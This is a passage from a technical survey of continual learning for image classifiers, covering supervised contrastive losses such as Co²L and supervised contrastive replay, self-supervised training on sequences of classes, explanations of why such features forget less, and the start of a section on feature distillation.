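The replay and distillation methods described so far mostly keep the cross-entropy loss and its classifier head. A supervised contrastive loss trains the encoder without a classifier head. It compares images, as SimCLR does, and uses the labels to decide which ones belong together. Davari and colleagues found that an encoder trained this way, without replay, kept more probe accuracy on old classes than one trained with cross-entropy. Several methods published since 2021 combine the loss with a replay buffer.

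### The loss on four images

Prannay Khosla and colleagues introduced the loss in 2020. Each image $a$ in a batch takes a turn as the anchor and contributes

$$\ell_a = -\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{p \in P_a} \log \frac{e^{s_{ap}/\tau}}{\sum_{b \neq a} e^{s_{ab}/\tau}}, \qquad s_{ab} = z_a \cdot z_b$$

Here $z_a$ is the projector's output for image $a$, scaled to length 1, so $s_{ab}$ is the similarity between images $a$ and $b$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The set $P_a$ contains the anchor's positives, which are the other images in the batch with the same label. The remaining images are negatives. The loss for the batch is the sum of $\ell_a$ over all its images.

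Suppose a batch has two cats and two dogs, and the projector's output has two dimensions, so that each image is a direction on a circle. The cats lie at 0° and 60°, the dogs at 90° and 180°, and $\tau$ is 0.5. (In practice each image enters the batch as two augmented views, so an anchor always has a positive. The example uses one view of each.)

| Anchor | Similarity to its positive | Similarities to the negatives | Fraction inside the log | Loss |
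|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0° | 0.50 | 0.00, −1.00 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Cat at 60° | 0.50 | 0.87, −0.50 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Dog at 90° | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.03 |
| Dog at 180° | 0.00 | −1.00, −0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The total loss is 3.96. The dog at 90° contributes about half of it because a cat is only 30° away while the other dog is 90° away. SimCLR, which ignores labels, would count the two cats as negatives and push them apart. The total supervised loss is lowest, at 0.14, when both cats share one direction and both dogs share the opposite one.

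A supervised contrastive loss has no class-specific weight vectors, so new images cannot lengthen the new classes' vectors or suppress the old classes' vectors. The head's recency bias therefore cannot develop while the encoder trains. It can return when a classifier is fitted to the finished features, because old classes still have far fewer images. The encoder can also still drift.

### Co²L

Cha, Lee and Shin (2021) built *Co²L*, a full class-incremental method, on this loss. Each batch mixes current and stored images without oversampling the stored ones. The training loss has two parts.

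The first part is the supervised contrastive loss with one change: only images from the current task serve as anchors. If the cats in the example came from the buffer and the dogs from the current task, the two cat rows would drop out and the total would be 2.44. The cats would still appear in the dogs' denominators, so the dogs would move away from them, but no term would pull the cats together. This change is meant to keep the encoder from overfitting to the few stored images. In plots of the features, stored images bunched together under the original loss but spread out much like the rest of their class under the modified loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues later measured the same bunching under cross-entropy, where it means the head is trained on features that vary less than the class does.

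With a 200-image buffer on CIFAR-10, the change raised accuracy from 60.49% to 65.57%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When Cha, Lee and Shin kept every old image available, the original loss did better, and the gap closed only as they increased the weight of the second part of the training loss.

That second part is distillation of similarities. For each image, a softmax turns its similarities to the other images in the batch into a set of probabilities:

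$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\kappa)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\kappa)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRD}} = -\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_{i,j}^{\text{past}} \log p_{i,j}$$

The past probabilities come from a frozen copy of the network saved at the end of the previous task. Since the loss depends only on similarities, rotating all the vectors together does not change it. On CIFAR-10 the temperature $\kappa$ was 0.01 for the frozen copy and 0.2 for the current network. A neighbour whose similarity is 0.05 higher gets 148 times the weight at 0.01 but only 1.3 times at 0.2, so the past probabilities mostly reflect which images were closest to each other.

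After training, Co²L freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier on images from the last task and the buffer. To avoid recency bias, it draws a class first and then an image from that class, so an old class with about 20 stored images is sampled as often as a new one with 5,000.

The table gives class-incremental accuracy, in per cent, over all classes after the last task. CIFAR-10 was split into five tasks of two classes and Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of twenty. Both used full labels and a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The buffer size is the total number of stored images, so a buffer of 200 holds one image per class on Tiny-ImageNet. DER++ is a replay method that also stores the network's old outputs.

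| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with cross-entropy | 44.79 | 57.74 | 8.49 | 9.99 |
| DER++ | 64.88 | 72.70 | 10.96 | 19.38 |
| Co²L | 65.57 | 74.26 | 13.88 | 20.12 |

Co²L is far more accurate than plain replay, but its 0.7-point lead over DER++ on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images is smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than a point for each method.

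In an ablation on CIFAR-10, training the encoder with the contrastive loss alone, without stored images or distillation, and then fitting the classifier with the help of 200 stored images gave 53.25% accuracy, 8 points above plain replay. Adding the 200 images to the encoder's training barely improved this, to 53.57%. Adding distillation instead gave 58.89%, and adding both gave 65.57%. The stored images help the encoder mainly by letting the distillation loss preserve its representations of old images.

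### Supervised contrastive replay

*Supervised Contrastive Replay* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies the loss to online class-incremental learning, a harder setting in which each new image is available for training only once. New images arrive ten at a time. The method adds 100 stored images, makes an augmented copy of each of the 110, and computes the supervised contrastive loss on the 220 resulting vectors. Stored images serve as anchors too, and the method doesn't use distillation.

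At test time the method discards the projector and uses a nearest class mean classifier. It computes the class means from the buffer with the current encoder, so they change when the encoder does. Adding a class requires no new weights.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent, measured without giving the model the task identity. The experiments split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and CIFAR-100 into ten, and used full labels and a reduced ResNet-18. Joint training on all tasks for 50 epochs reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 49.6% on CIFAR-100.

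| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | CIFAR-10, 1,000 stored | CIFAR-100, 1,000 stored | CIFAR-100, 2,000 stored | CIFAR-100, 5,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, own head | 29.0 | 37.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| Replay, nearest class mean | 40.8 | 49.4 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 28.3 |
| Supervised contrastive replay | 59.6 | 65.7 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 37.8 |

The middle row shows that replacing the head with class means accounts for 6.3 of the 18.2 points gained on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images. The other 11.9 come from the contrastive loss and the augmented copies it needs, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

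Nearest class mean also helped four other replay methods. One of them, ASER, did slightly better with class means and 1,000 stored images (22.0%) than with its own head and 5,000 (21.7%). The gains were smaller for GSS, which chooses stored images by their gradients, because its buffer sometimes held no images of a class. Even with the head removed, supervised contrastive replay was still slightly biased towards recent classes.

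### Keeping the head and adding the loss

Ni, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, added a contrastive loss to the cross-entropy loss but kept a jointly trained head. They call the method contrastive class concentration (C4IL).

Ni, Wei and colleagues motivated their work by breaking down the accuracy lost on ten-task CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-32, full labels and no stored images. Fine-tuning ended at 9.5% and Learning without Forgetting at 28.2%. Retraining the head of the Learning without Forgetting model on all the data gave 47.2%, and joint training gave 77.4%. Under Learning without Forgetting, a probe restricted to the first task's classes stayed at about 84% throughout, so the features had not lost the distinctions within that task. Ni, Wei and colleagues attribute the whole 30.2-point gap between the retrained head and joint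 training to confusion between classes from different tasks. Part of the gap probably has another cause, since Hess and colleagues later found that seeing less data at a time lowers accuracy even when every part contains every class.

The contrastive loss should help with this confusion when a batch contains both old and new classes. C4IL also uses distillation on both the outputs and the features. With 2,000 stored images, its average accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100 was 66.79%, against 60.88% for BiC and 55.51% for iCaRL. Without stored images, it was 44.04%, against 39.89% for Learning without Forgetting. These averages leave out the first task, so they are lower than averages that include it.

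Nie and colleagues use the same design in 2026. They train a classifier with cross-entropy and add a supervised contrastive term that separates the real features of new images from generated features of old classes. The generated features replace a buffer, but they still give the loss old examples to contrast with new ones.

### A bound for similarity distillation

*Provable Contrastive Continual Learning* (Wen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains why preserving similarities should protect the contrastive loss on old tasks, for a simplified loss with one positive $x^+$ and one negative $x^-$ per anchor. Let $v$ be the anchor's similarity to the positive minus its similarity to the negative. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-v})$, and $v$ lies between −2 and 2 because features have length 1.

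Let $q$ be the probability that the old network assigns to the positive. The distillation loss for one anchor then equals

$$\log(1 + e^{-v}) + (1 - q)\,v$$

where $v$ is now the new network's value. The first term is the new network's contrastive loss. The second can be negative, but never below $-2(1-q)$, which is small if the old network was confident. A low distillation loss and a good old network therefore force a low contrastive loss on the new one. For any data $D$,

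$$L_{\text{con}}(f_t; D) \le \alpha\, L_{\text{con}}(f_{t-1}; D) + L_{\text{dis}} + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2e^2}{1+e^2} \approx 1.76, \quad \beta \approx 0.015$$

Applying this from task to task bounds the final network's contrastive loss, summed over all tasks, by a weighted sum of the training losses from each task. The first task's training loss has weight $\alpha^{T-1}$, which is 9.6 for five tasks and 163 for ten. Wen and colleagues see this as a reason a well-trained starting network helps.

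The theorem covers less than class-incremental learning requires. An anchor's negatives come from its own task, so the bound applies to separation between classes in the same task, such as cats and dogs, but not between classes from different tasks, such as cats and cows. The theorem's distillation loss is computed over the whole distribution of past data, whereas Co²L has only the current images and a small buffer. The theorem also bounds a loss and does not connect that loss to accuracy.

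The bound is also loose. With one negative, the loss on a task lies between 0.13 and 2.13, so the total over ten tasks is at most 21.3. The bound for ten tasks would exceed 47 even if every training run reached the minimum. An appendix extends the result to $k$ negatives, where $\alpha = 2e^2/(k+e^2)$. The extra weight on early tasks disappears with eight or more negatives, because $\alpha$ is then below 1, and real batches have hundreds.

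The theory led to CILA, a version of Co²L whose distillation weight adapts to the losses on earlier tasks and never falls below 1. In the same tests, CILA raised class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.57% to 67.06% with 200 stored images and from 74.26% to 76.03% with 500. On Tiny-ImageNet the gains were 0.7 and 0.5 points. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but the CIFAR-10 gain with 200 stored images is about as large as the variation between runs.

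### Reserving regions for future tasks

The loss can only separate classes that appear in the same batch, so one remedy is to decide in advance where each task's features will go. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (Tang, Wang and Chen, 2025) fixes one centre per task on the unit sphere before training, with the centres as far apart as possible. For five tasks, any two centres are 104.5° apart.

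Two penalties then keep a task near its centre. One pulls the mean of the task's features towards the centre. The other applies when two images of different classes in the task have a similarity below a threshold $k$, which stops the loss from spreading the classes over the whole sphere. Tang and colleagues prove that under this constraint the supervised contrastive loss still arranges the task's $K$ classes evenly, in a smaller simplex of radius

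$$\rho = \sqrt{\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)(1-k)}$$

Without the constraint, two classes would end up 180° apart. With five tasks of two classes, the regions stay disjoint if the two classes in each task are at most 104.5° apart. The paper's recommended margin lowers this limit to about 97°.

The method also distils the stored images' features. It can be added to existing contrastive methods, and the table shows their class-incremental accuracy in per cent with and without it, using 200 stored images and full labels. CIFAR-100 was split into five tasks of twenty classes. CCLIS, from 2024, weights the stored images to estimate the distribution of past data.

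| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co²L | 65.57 → 70.59 | 27.73 → 32.48 | 13.88 → 14.30 |
| CILA | 67.06 → 71.80 | 30.18 → 33.13 | 14.55 → 15.51 |
| CCLIS | 74.95 → 76.33 | 42.39 → 44.48 | 16.13 → 17.16 |

Regions account for only part of this. On CIFAR-10, Co²L reached 67.31% with regions alone, 67.86% with the extra distillation alone, and 70.59% with both. CCLIS without regions also beats Co²L with regions on every dataset in the table. The choice of dataset in the Co²L paper favors Co²L. On CIFAR-100 with the same 200 images, DER reached 31.23%, which is higher than plain Co²L and only about one percentage point below Co²L with regions.

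The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is small. Tang and colleagues attribute this to crowding, because a region has to hold many similar classes. But their CIFAR-100 tasks also had twenty classes each, so Tiny-ImageNet's harder images and larger number of regions (ten rather than five) must matter too. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, adding the method to Co²L lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 7.2%.

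The scheme requires an estimate of the number of tasks, though overestimating did little harm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), which concerns learning new classes from a few examples, raises the more basic objection that all such schemes allocate space in advance, which is hard to match to the classes that arrive later. The position of a fixed centre does not depend on whether the next task resembles an earlier one.

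### Why the features last longer

Networks trained with cross-entropy may forget because they discard too much information. Masip and colleagues say this happens through neural collapse and the "tunnel effect", which compresses the deeper layers' features into few dimensions, especially when a task has few classes. Self-supervised losses mostly avoid the problem, but this does not mean that contrastive losses in general keep features varied.

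The supervised contrastive loss doesn't fit that account. In the four-image example, the loss was lowest when both cats were in the same place. With balanced classes, it is lowest at the same collapsed arrangement that cross-entropy training approaches. If collapse alone determined how much a network forgets, the two losses should cause about the same amount of forgetting.

The classifier uses the encoder's features, which may keep variation that the projector's output has lost. This is plausible, and it is why Tang and colleagues apply their region penalties to the encoder's features, but ablations give little support for it as the main cause. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, Mai and colleagues found no significant difference between a projector with a hidden layer, a linear projector and no projector. Their network saw each new image only once, so the result may not hold for long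 training.

The choice of layer matters for distillation. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, Cha, Lee and Shin got 65.57% accuracy by distilling similarities at the projector's output and 53.42% by distilling them at the encoder's. Matching the projector's raw outputs gave only 53.10%, so the result also depends on what is distilled. Masip and colleagues report that a projector used for distillation also improved ordinary supervised training, so its benefit isn't specific to contrastive losses.

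Contrastive training uses heavy cropping and colour augmentation, which could improve any encoder. Ni, Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images. In the table, the linear probe covers all 100 classes, and the last column is the method's own accuracy after the final task, both in per cent.

| Variant | Linear probe | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C4IL | 56.24 | 52.30 |
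| C4IL without strong augmentation | 52.71 | 49.40 |
| C4IL without feature distillation | 53.42 | 50.60 |
| C4IL without labels in the contrastive loss | 51.48 | 46.37 |
| *iCaRL* | 49.62 | 44.84 |
| *iCaRL* with strong augmentation | 45.23 | 41.21 |

Strong augmentation raises C4IL's probe accuracy by about 3.5 points but lowers *iCaRL*'s by 4.4, so it helps only in combination with the contrastive loss. Without strong augmentation, C4IL's features are still 3 points better than *iCaRL*'s. Removing the labels hurts C4IL most, which fits poorly with the idea that contrastive features last because they ignore classes.

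Fitting the classifier separately explains about a third of the gain in Mai and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results. It cannot explain C4IL's better probe scores, because a probe gives every encoder a new classifier. Cha, Lee and Shin also compared encoders by giving each a new classifier, but they trained the encoders without any protection against forgetting. They trained one ResNet-18 on five-task CIFAR-10 with the contrastive loss and another jointly with its classifier head, then fitted a new linear classifier to each using all the data from the tasks seen so far. Accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 66.46% for the contrastive encoder and 21.79% for the other.

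So the features themselves differ, although the 45-point gap is much larger than other measurements suggest. Davari and colleagues used within-task probes on ten-task CIFAR-100 and found a gap of less than 6 points. Two-class tasks may widen the gap, because a cross-entropy network can separate two classes using very few features.

Cha, Lee and Shin illustrate this with a network that learns to tell apples from bananas. It can rely on colour, but colour doesn't help once strawberries are added. If the network has also learned shape and texture, the next task can use those features, and training on that task preserves them. In their experiment, a classifier fitted to all ten classes was also far more accurate with the contrastive encoder on tasks the encoder had not yet seen, at 62.76% against 32.77%. On this view, the contrastive encoder forgets less because later tasks reuse the features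 it has learned, so they need no separate protection. This agrees with Hess and colleagues' finding that most of the gain from any one task is lost under this loss too.

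## Learning features without labels on a sequence of classes

If an encoder forgets less when it learns more than the current labels require, then training without labels should reduce forgetting. In this setting, a self-supervised loss trains the encoder and its projector on the images of each task in turn. Labels are used only at the end, to evaluate the frozen features with kNN or a linear probe.

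In *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Rao, Visin and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to learn features without labels on a sequence of classes. They used MNIST digits and Omniglot characters, and gave the network no task labels. Most later work uses photographs.

### Two losses without negatives

In *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021) compared training with and without labels on the same task sequences. They used SimSiam and Barlow Twins instead of SimCLR's loss, which needs large batches to supply its negative examples.

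SimSiam makes two augmented views of an image and computes their projector outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. A further small network, the predictor, turns these into $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(p_1, \bar z_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(p_2, \bar z_1)$$

where the bar means that training treats the vector as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without that step, the network could minimise the loss by giving every image the same vector.

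Barlow Twins computes the correlation $C_{ij}$, over a batch, between output $i$ of the projector for one view and output $j$ for the other:

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is lowest when each output is the same for both views, and the second is lowest when different outputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a projector has two outputs and both respond only to fur. All four correlations are 1, so the first sum is zero and the second is 2. The loss can fall only if one output starts to respond to something else.

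### Less forgetting under a probe

Madaan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes and on CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks of five. Their kNN probe used all the training labels but searched for neighbours only within the test image's own task, so this is a task-incremental test. Random guessing would score 50% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over tasks, and mean forgetting, both in per cent. DER and LUMP had a buffer of 200 images, which is two per class on CIFAR-100, and the other runs had no buffer.

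| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 forgetting | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, fine-tuning | 82.87 | 14.26 | 61.08 | 31.23 |
| Labels, DER | 91.35 | 5.65 | 79.52 | 12.80 |
| SimSiam, fine-tuning | 90.11 | 5.42 | 75.42 | 10.19 |
| Barlow Twins, fine-tuning | 87.72 | 4.08 | 71.97 | 9.45 |
| SimSiam, LUMP | 91.00 | 2.92 | 82.30 | 4.71 |
| Labels, joint training | 97.77 | – | 93.89 | – |
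| SimSiam, joint training | 95.76 | – | 86.31 | – |

Without any protection against forgetting, the self-supervised networks forgot about a third as much as the supervised one. Part of this gap could arise because a network that learned less has less to forget. For $T$ tasks, the average of each task's best accuracy equals the final accuracy plus $(T-1)/T$ times the mean forgetting, so it can be computed from the table. On CIFAR-10 this average is about 94% for both supervised fine-tuning and SimSiam. On CIFAR-100 it is 91% with labels and 85% with SimSiam. The self-supervised network therefore did learn less on CIFAR-100, but that 6-point difference cannot account for a 21-point difference in forgetting.

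The choice of probe is a bigger worry. When Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison, self-supervised training beat supervised fine-tuning by about 5 points with a kNN classifier but only matched it with a linear probe. Some of the advantage may come from how well the features suit nearest-neighbour classification.

LUMP (Lifelong Unsupervised Mixup) is Madaan and colleagues' own addition. It blends each new image, pixel by pixel, with a random image from the buffer:

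$$\tilde x = \lambda\, x_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{old}}$$

The blending weight $\lambda$ is random. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cow appears with a faint cat laid over it, and the self-supervised loss treats the blend as an ordinary image. Supervised training with the same blending has to mix the labels as well. On CIFAR-100, LUMP ended 4 points below joint SimSiam training. On CIFAR-10, it scored lower than SimSiam with weight regularisation, which stores no images and reached 92.75%.

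In *Self-Supervised Class Incremental Learning*, Ni and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with SimCLR's loss. They evaluated it with a linear probe trained on full labels for all the classes seen so far, without task identity. After five tasks of twenty classes, the self-supervised encoder scored 70%, against 58% for *iCaRL*, although *iCaRL* used labels and stored images. After ten tasks of ten classes, the scores were 65% and 50%. (The paper's introduction gives 69.8% for the ten-task result, but 65% fits the gap to joint training reported in the results section.) They also grouped the classes by meaning, so that one task might hold only animals and another only goods. With ten tasks, this change lowered the self-supervised encoder's score by about 2 points and *iCaRL*'s by at least 10.

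With more data, the loss from sequential training can be very small. In *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into four groups of 250 and trained on the groups in order with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. They then tested the encoders on 12 other datasets. Sequential training was about as good as joint training when the groups were random. It was clearly worse when the groups were chosen to be as different from each other as possible, but replaying 10% of the old images or regularising the weights recovered much of the difference. Supervised encoders fell much further behind their jointly trained versions in every case. However, these tests measure how well the features transfer to new data, and an encoder can do well on them after forgetting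 much about particular old classes.

### Features that do not depend on the current labels

In their 2026 survey, Masip and colleagues give three reasons why leaving out the labels can help. The simplest is that self-supervised losses teach features that describe images in general. SimCLR's loss trains a network to tell each photograph from every other, so it rewards learning shape and texture, which a network separating apples from bananas by colour can ignore.

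Features learned without labels transferred better than supervised ones in tests by Madaan and colleagues, who trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and ran a kNN probe on CIFAR-100. After joint training on all classes at once, SimSiam features scored 39.55% and supervised features 27.68%. After sequential training, the scores were 34.52% and 17.42%. Ni and colleagues found that their encoder's accuracy on early classes rose as it trained on later ones, when one probe covered the whole dataset throughout. Similarly, the probe score of Davari and colleagues' SimCLR network on the first task stayed nearly flat.

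As with the supervised contrastive loss, the old classes may stay recognisable only because later tasks teach much the same features.

### Collapse and the tunnel effect

The second explanation concerns what supervised training discards. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to every layer. By layer 7, the probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added almost nothing to the accuracy and confined the features to fewer and fewer directions. They measured this with the numerical rank, the number of singular values of the features' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. The rank in the tunnel fell to about ten, the number of classes, within the first 75 training steps.

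A probe for classes the network had not trained on was most accurate just before the tunnel and became less accurate within it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, which is a problem for class-incremental learning, where a task may have only two classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained the network on two halves of CIFAR-10 in turn, with a separate head for each. They then used the old data to relearn the first task, once from the early layers alone and once from the early layers followed by the tunnel saved after task 1. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 on two halves of ImageNet-100. All numbers are percentage accuracy on the first task, and neither group used a replay buffer.

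| Network | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | ImageNet-100, 32 pixels | ImageNet-100, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 92.04 | 64.04 | 74.36 |
| After task 2 | 50.84 | 20.44 | 20.44 |
| Relearned from early layers and old tunnel | 56.1 | 51.40 | 57.24 |
| Relearned from early layers alone | 74.4 | 45.60 | 52.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the late layers (the tunnel) hid information that the early layers still had. On ImageNet-100, the late layers helped at both image sizes, so they had learned something useful. These results make it hard to treat the tunnel as a general cause of forgetting.

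Harun and colleagues then measured the tunnel effect in 64 supervised networks. It was strong in 39 and negligible in 4. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, while more classes, larger images, and random cropping and flipping all made the effect weaker. The influence of augmentation matters here because self-supervised methods use much heavier augmentation than these networks had. Harun and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the loss or the augmentation makes self-supervised features general. Among eight widely used encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, they found weak tunnels in the supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s, and none in most of the others.

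Marczak and colleagues found direct evidence that self-supervised features collapse less by examining the singular values of a ResNet-18's features after each task. With plain supervised training, 95% of the variance lay in about as many directions as there were classes, and the number of directions usually shrank with each new task. Barlow Twins spread the variance over many more directions, and in a five-task sequence its features became more varied as training went on.

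### Flatter minima

The remaining explanation is geometrical. At the end of a task the weights sit near a minimum of that task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. If later training moves them by $\Delta$, the old loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. For a single weight that moves by 0.5, a curvature of 8 raises the loss by 1 and a curvature of 2 raises it by 0.25. A network in a flat minimum can therefore travel further before it forgets.

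Madaan and colleagues plotted the loss surface of the first CIFAR-100 task by perturbing the weights in random directions. After all twenty tasks, the surface was flatter and smoother for the self-supervised networks, but right after the first task the surfaces looked much alike. If flatness protected the self-supervised networks, we would expect their surfaces to already be flatter at that point, before any forgetting. A rough surface at the end could just as well be a result of forgetting as its cause. Hu and colleagues also found wider minima in self-supervised networks, but they offer the link to forgetting as a hypothesis, and I would also treat it as one.

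### Supervised training with a projector

All the self-supervised networks in these comparisons had a projector, and the plain supervised ones did not. Marczak and colleagues asked whether the projector, rather than the absence of labels, explained the difference in results. They borrowed a design from *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (2021), which places a projector between the encoder and the classifier head. The projector consists of two linear layers with batch normalisation and a ReLU between them. After training, the projector is discarded and only the encoder is kept.

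The table gives the final kNN accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 trained on each sequence without a replay buffer or any other method to reduce forgetting. The kNN probe used all the training labels and classified among all classes without being given the task. Marczak and colleagues tried 42 probe settings for each network and reported the best result.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
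|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| Cross-entropy with projector | 65.9 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Supervised contrastive | 60.4 | 49.4 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| SimCLR | 72.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 54.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 76.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 |

In the first row and the last two, self-supervised features hold up better, as is usually found. In the second row, the opposite is true on three of the four sequences. The exception is CIFAR-10, where each task has two classes and self-supervised training is still clearly better. Perhaps labels for only two classes teach so little that it is better to ignore them, though Marczak and colleagues did not test this.

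The projector also matters more than the choice of supervised loss. On five-task CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training scored 23.7% without a projector and 58.1% with the best one. Mai and colleagues had found no such difference, but their network saw each image only once. Ni and colleagues saw the effect in self-supervised training too. Removing SimCLR's projector lowered its score by about 2 points after the first of five tasks and 12 points after the last, so the projector mainly helped the encoder retain what it had learned. The projector's depth and width hardly mattered in either study. In Marczak and colleagues' ablation, most of the gain over a linear projector came from batch normalisation. The linear projector scored 46.74%, adding batch normalisation raised this to 57.33%, and the full design reached 61.46%.

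Adding a projector to supervised training also spread the features over many directions, much as Barlow Twins does. This suggests that the collapse explanation is partly right, but that labels have little to do with the collapse. Features collapse in the layers next to the loss, and adding a projector means those layers can be discarded after training.

Marczak and colleagues also ran their test of CIFAR-10 followed by CIFAR-100 on the other networks. Plain supervised training had lost 12.4 points of kNN accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Barlow Twins lost 9.7 and supervised training with a projector lost 4.5. The Barlow Twins network ended at 79.1%, below the 80.8% of a network trained only on CIFAR-100, so training on CIFAR-10 first had lowered its accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 first did help with a shorter schedule and a lower learning rate, but those settings gave worse features at the end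 of a long sequence.

Good features don't guarantee an accurate classifier if the learner can't keep old images. Marczak and colleagues computed the class means of CIFAR-10 after the first task, trained on CIFAR-100, and then classified CIFAR-10 images with the old means. Accuracy was 55.3% for plain supervised training, 48.0% for Barlow Twins and 36.7% for supervised training with the projector. Means recomputed from the old data gave about 67%, 63% and 75%. The encoder trained with the projector had the best features, but they had also moved furthest, so the old means worked worst with it.

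Labels cost money and unlabelled images are nearly free, but supervised training needed few labels to do better than Barlow Twins, which uses none. On five-task CIFAR-100, supervised training with a projector overtook it with about 30% of the images, or 150 per class, without using the rest. It also stayed ahead when 40% of the labels were wrong.

### The gap to joint training, and the costs

An encoder that forgets less can still end well below joint training, and the gap grows with the number of tasks. In Ni and colleagues' runs on ImageNet-100, the self-supervised encoder ended 10 points below joint self-supervised training after five tasks and 15 points below after ten. On the full ImageNet, the gap was 6 points after five tasks (65.03% against 71.2%) and 10 points after ten (60.85% against 71.2%). Masip and colleagues report the same widening across several studies. On small datasets,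 joint training without labels also scores lower than joint training with labels, reaching 86.31% against 93.89% in Madaan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs.

Self-supervised training also takes a lot of computation. Marczak and colleagues trained self-supervised networks for 500 epochs per task and supervised networks for 100. Since the self-supervised losses process two views of each image, that is about ten times as many passes through the encoder. The self-supervised networks did worse with shorter schedules, and the supervised networks did worse with longer ones. Ni and colleagues used 300 epochs per task and batches of 1,080 images. Contrastive losses need large batches more than other self-supervised losses do, according to Masip and colleagues, and some methods, such as BYOL, can become unstable in plain fine-tuning. When replay is used with a long schedule, the network revisits the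 few stored images so often that it may overfit them.

Masip and colleagues also warn that training becomes unstable when each task has little data. Madaan and colleagues, however, found that self-supervised networks lost less accuracy than supervised ones when each CIFAR-100 task was cut from 2,500 images to 100 (about 16 points versus 32). The supervised networks had no projector, so it is unclear how much of this gap would remain in a fairer comparison.

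Sequential training can add new classes without retraining on old data. In Hu and colleagues' ImageNet runs, each new group of classes took about 16.5 hours, while joint training on all four groups took roughly four times as long.

### Vision transformers and masked images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, mostly small ones. Masip and colleagues list as an open question how DINO and JEPA, two families of self-supervised methods that suit vision transformers, behave when the data arrive in sequence.

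Somewhat more work exists on masked autoencoders, a form of masked image modelling. One group that Masip and colleagues cite found little forgetting with plain replay and a learning-rate schedule that has no fixed end. *Continual Self-Supervised Learning with Masked Autoencoders in Remote Sensing* (2025) introduced CoSMAE, which mixes old and new satellite images much as LUMP does and adds distillation. CoSMAE beat other continual-learning methods applied to masked autoencoders but took slightly longer to train. These results are hard to compare with the others because linear and kNN probes tend to underestimate masked models.

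Hess and colleagues' 2026 results on ImageNet-100 are not encouraging either. I-JEPA with a vision transformer ended about twice as far below joint training as Barlow Twins with a ResNet-18, even though there were no new classes to learn.

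## Distillation and replay for continual self-supervised learning

Distillation is the most common way to narrow the gap between joint training and self-supervised training on a sequence of tasks. Learning without Forgetting can't be applied directly because it compares class predictions, which a self-supervised network doesn't make. The comparison has to use the network's features instead.

### Why matching old features stops the encoder from learning

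The simplest version keeps a frozen copy of the network from the end of the previous task and penalises any difference between the two networks' features for the new images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)\rVert$$

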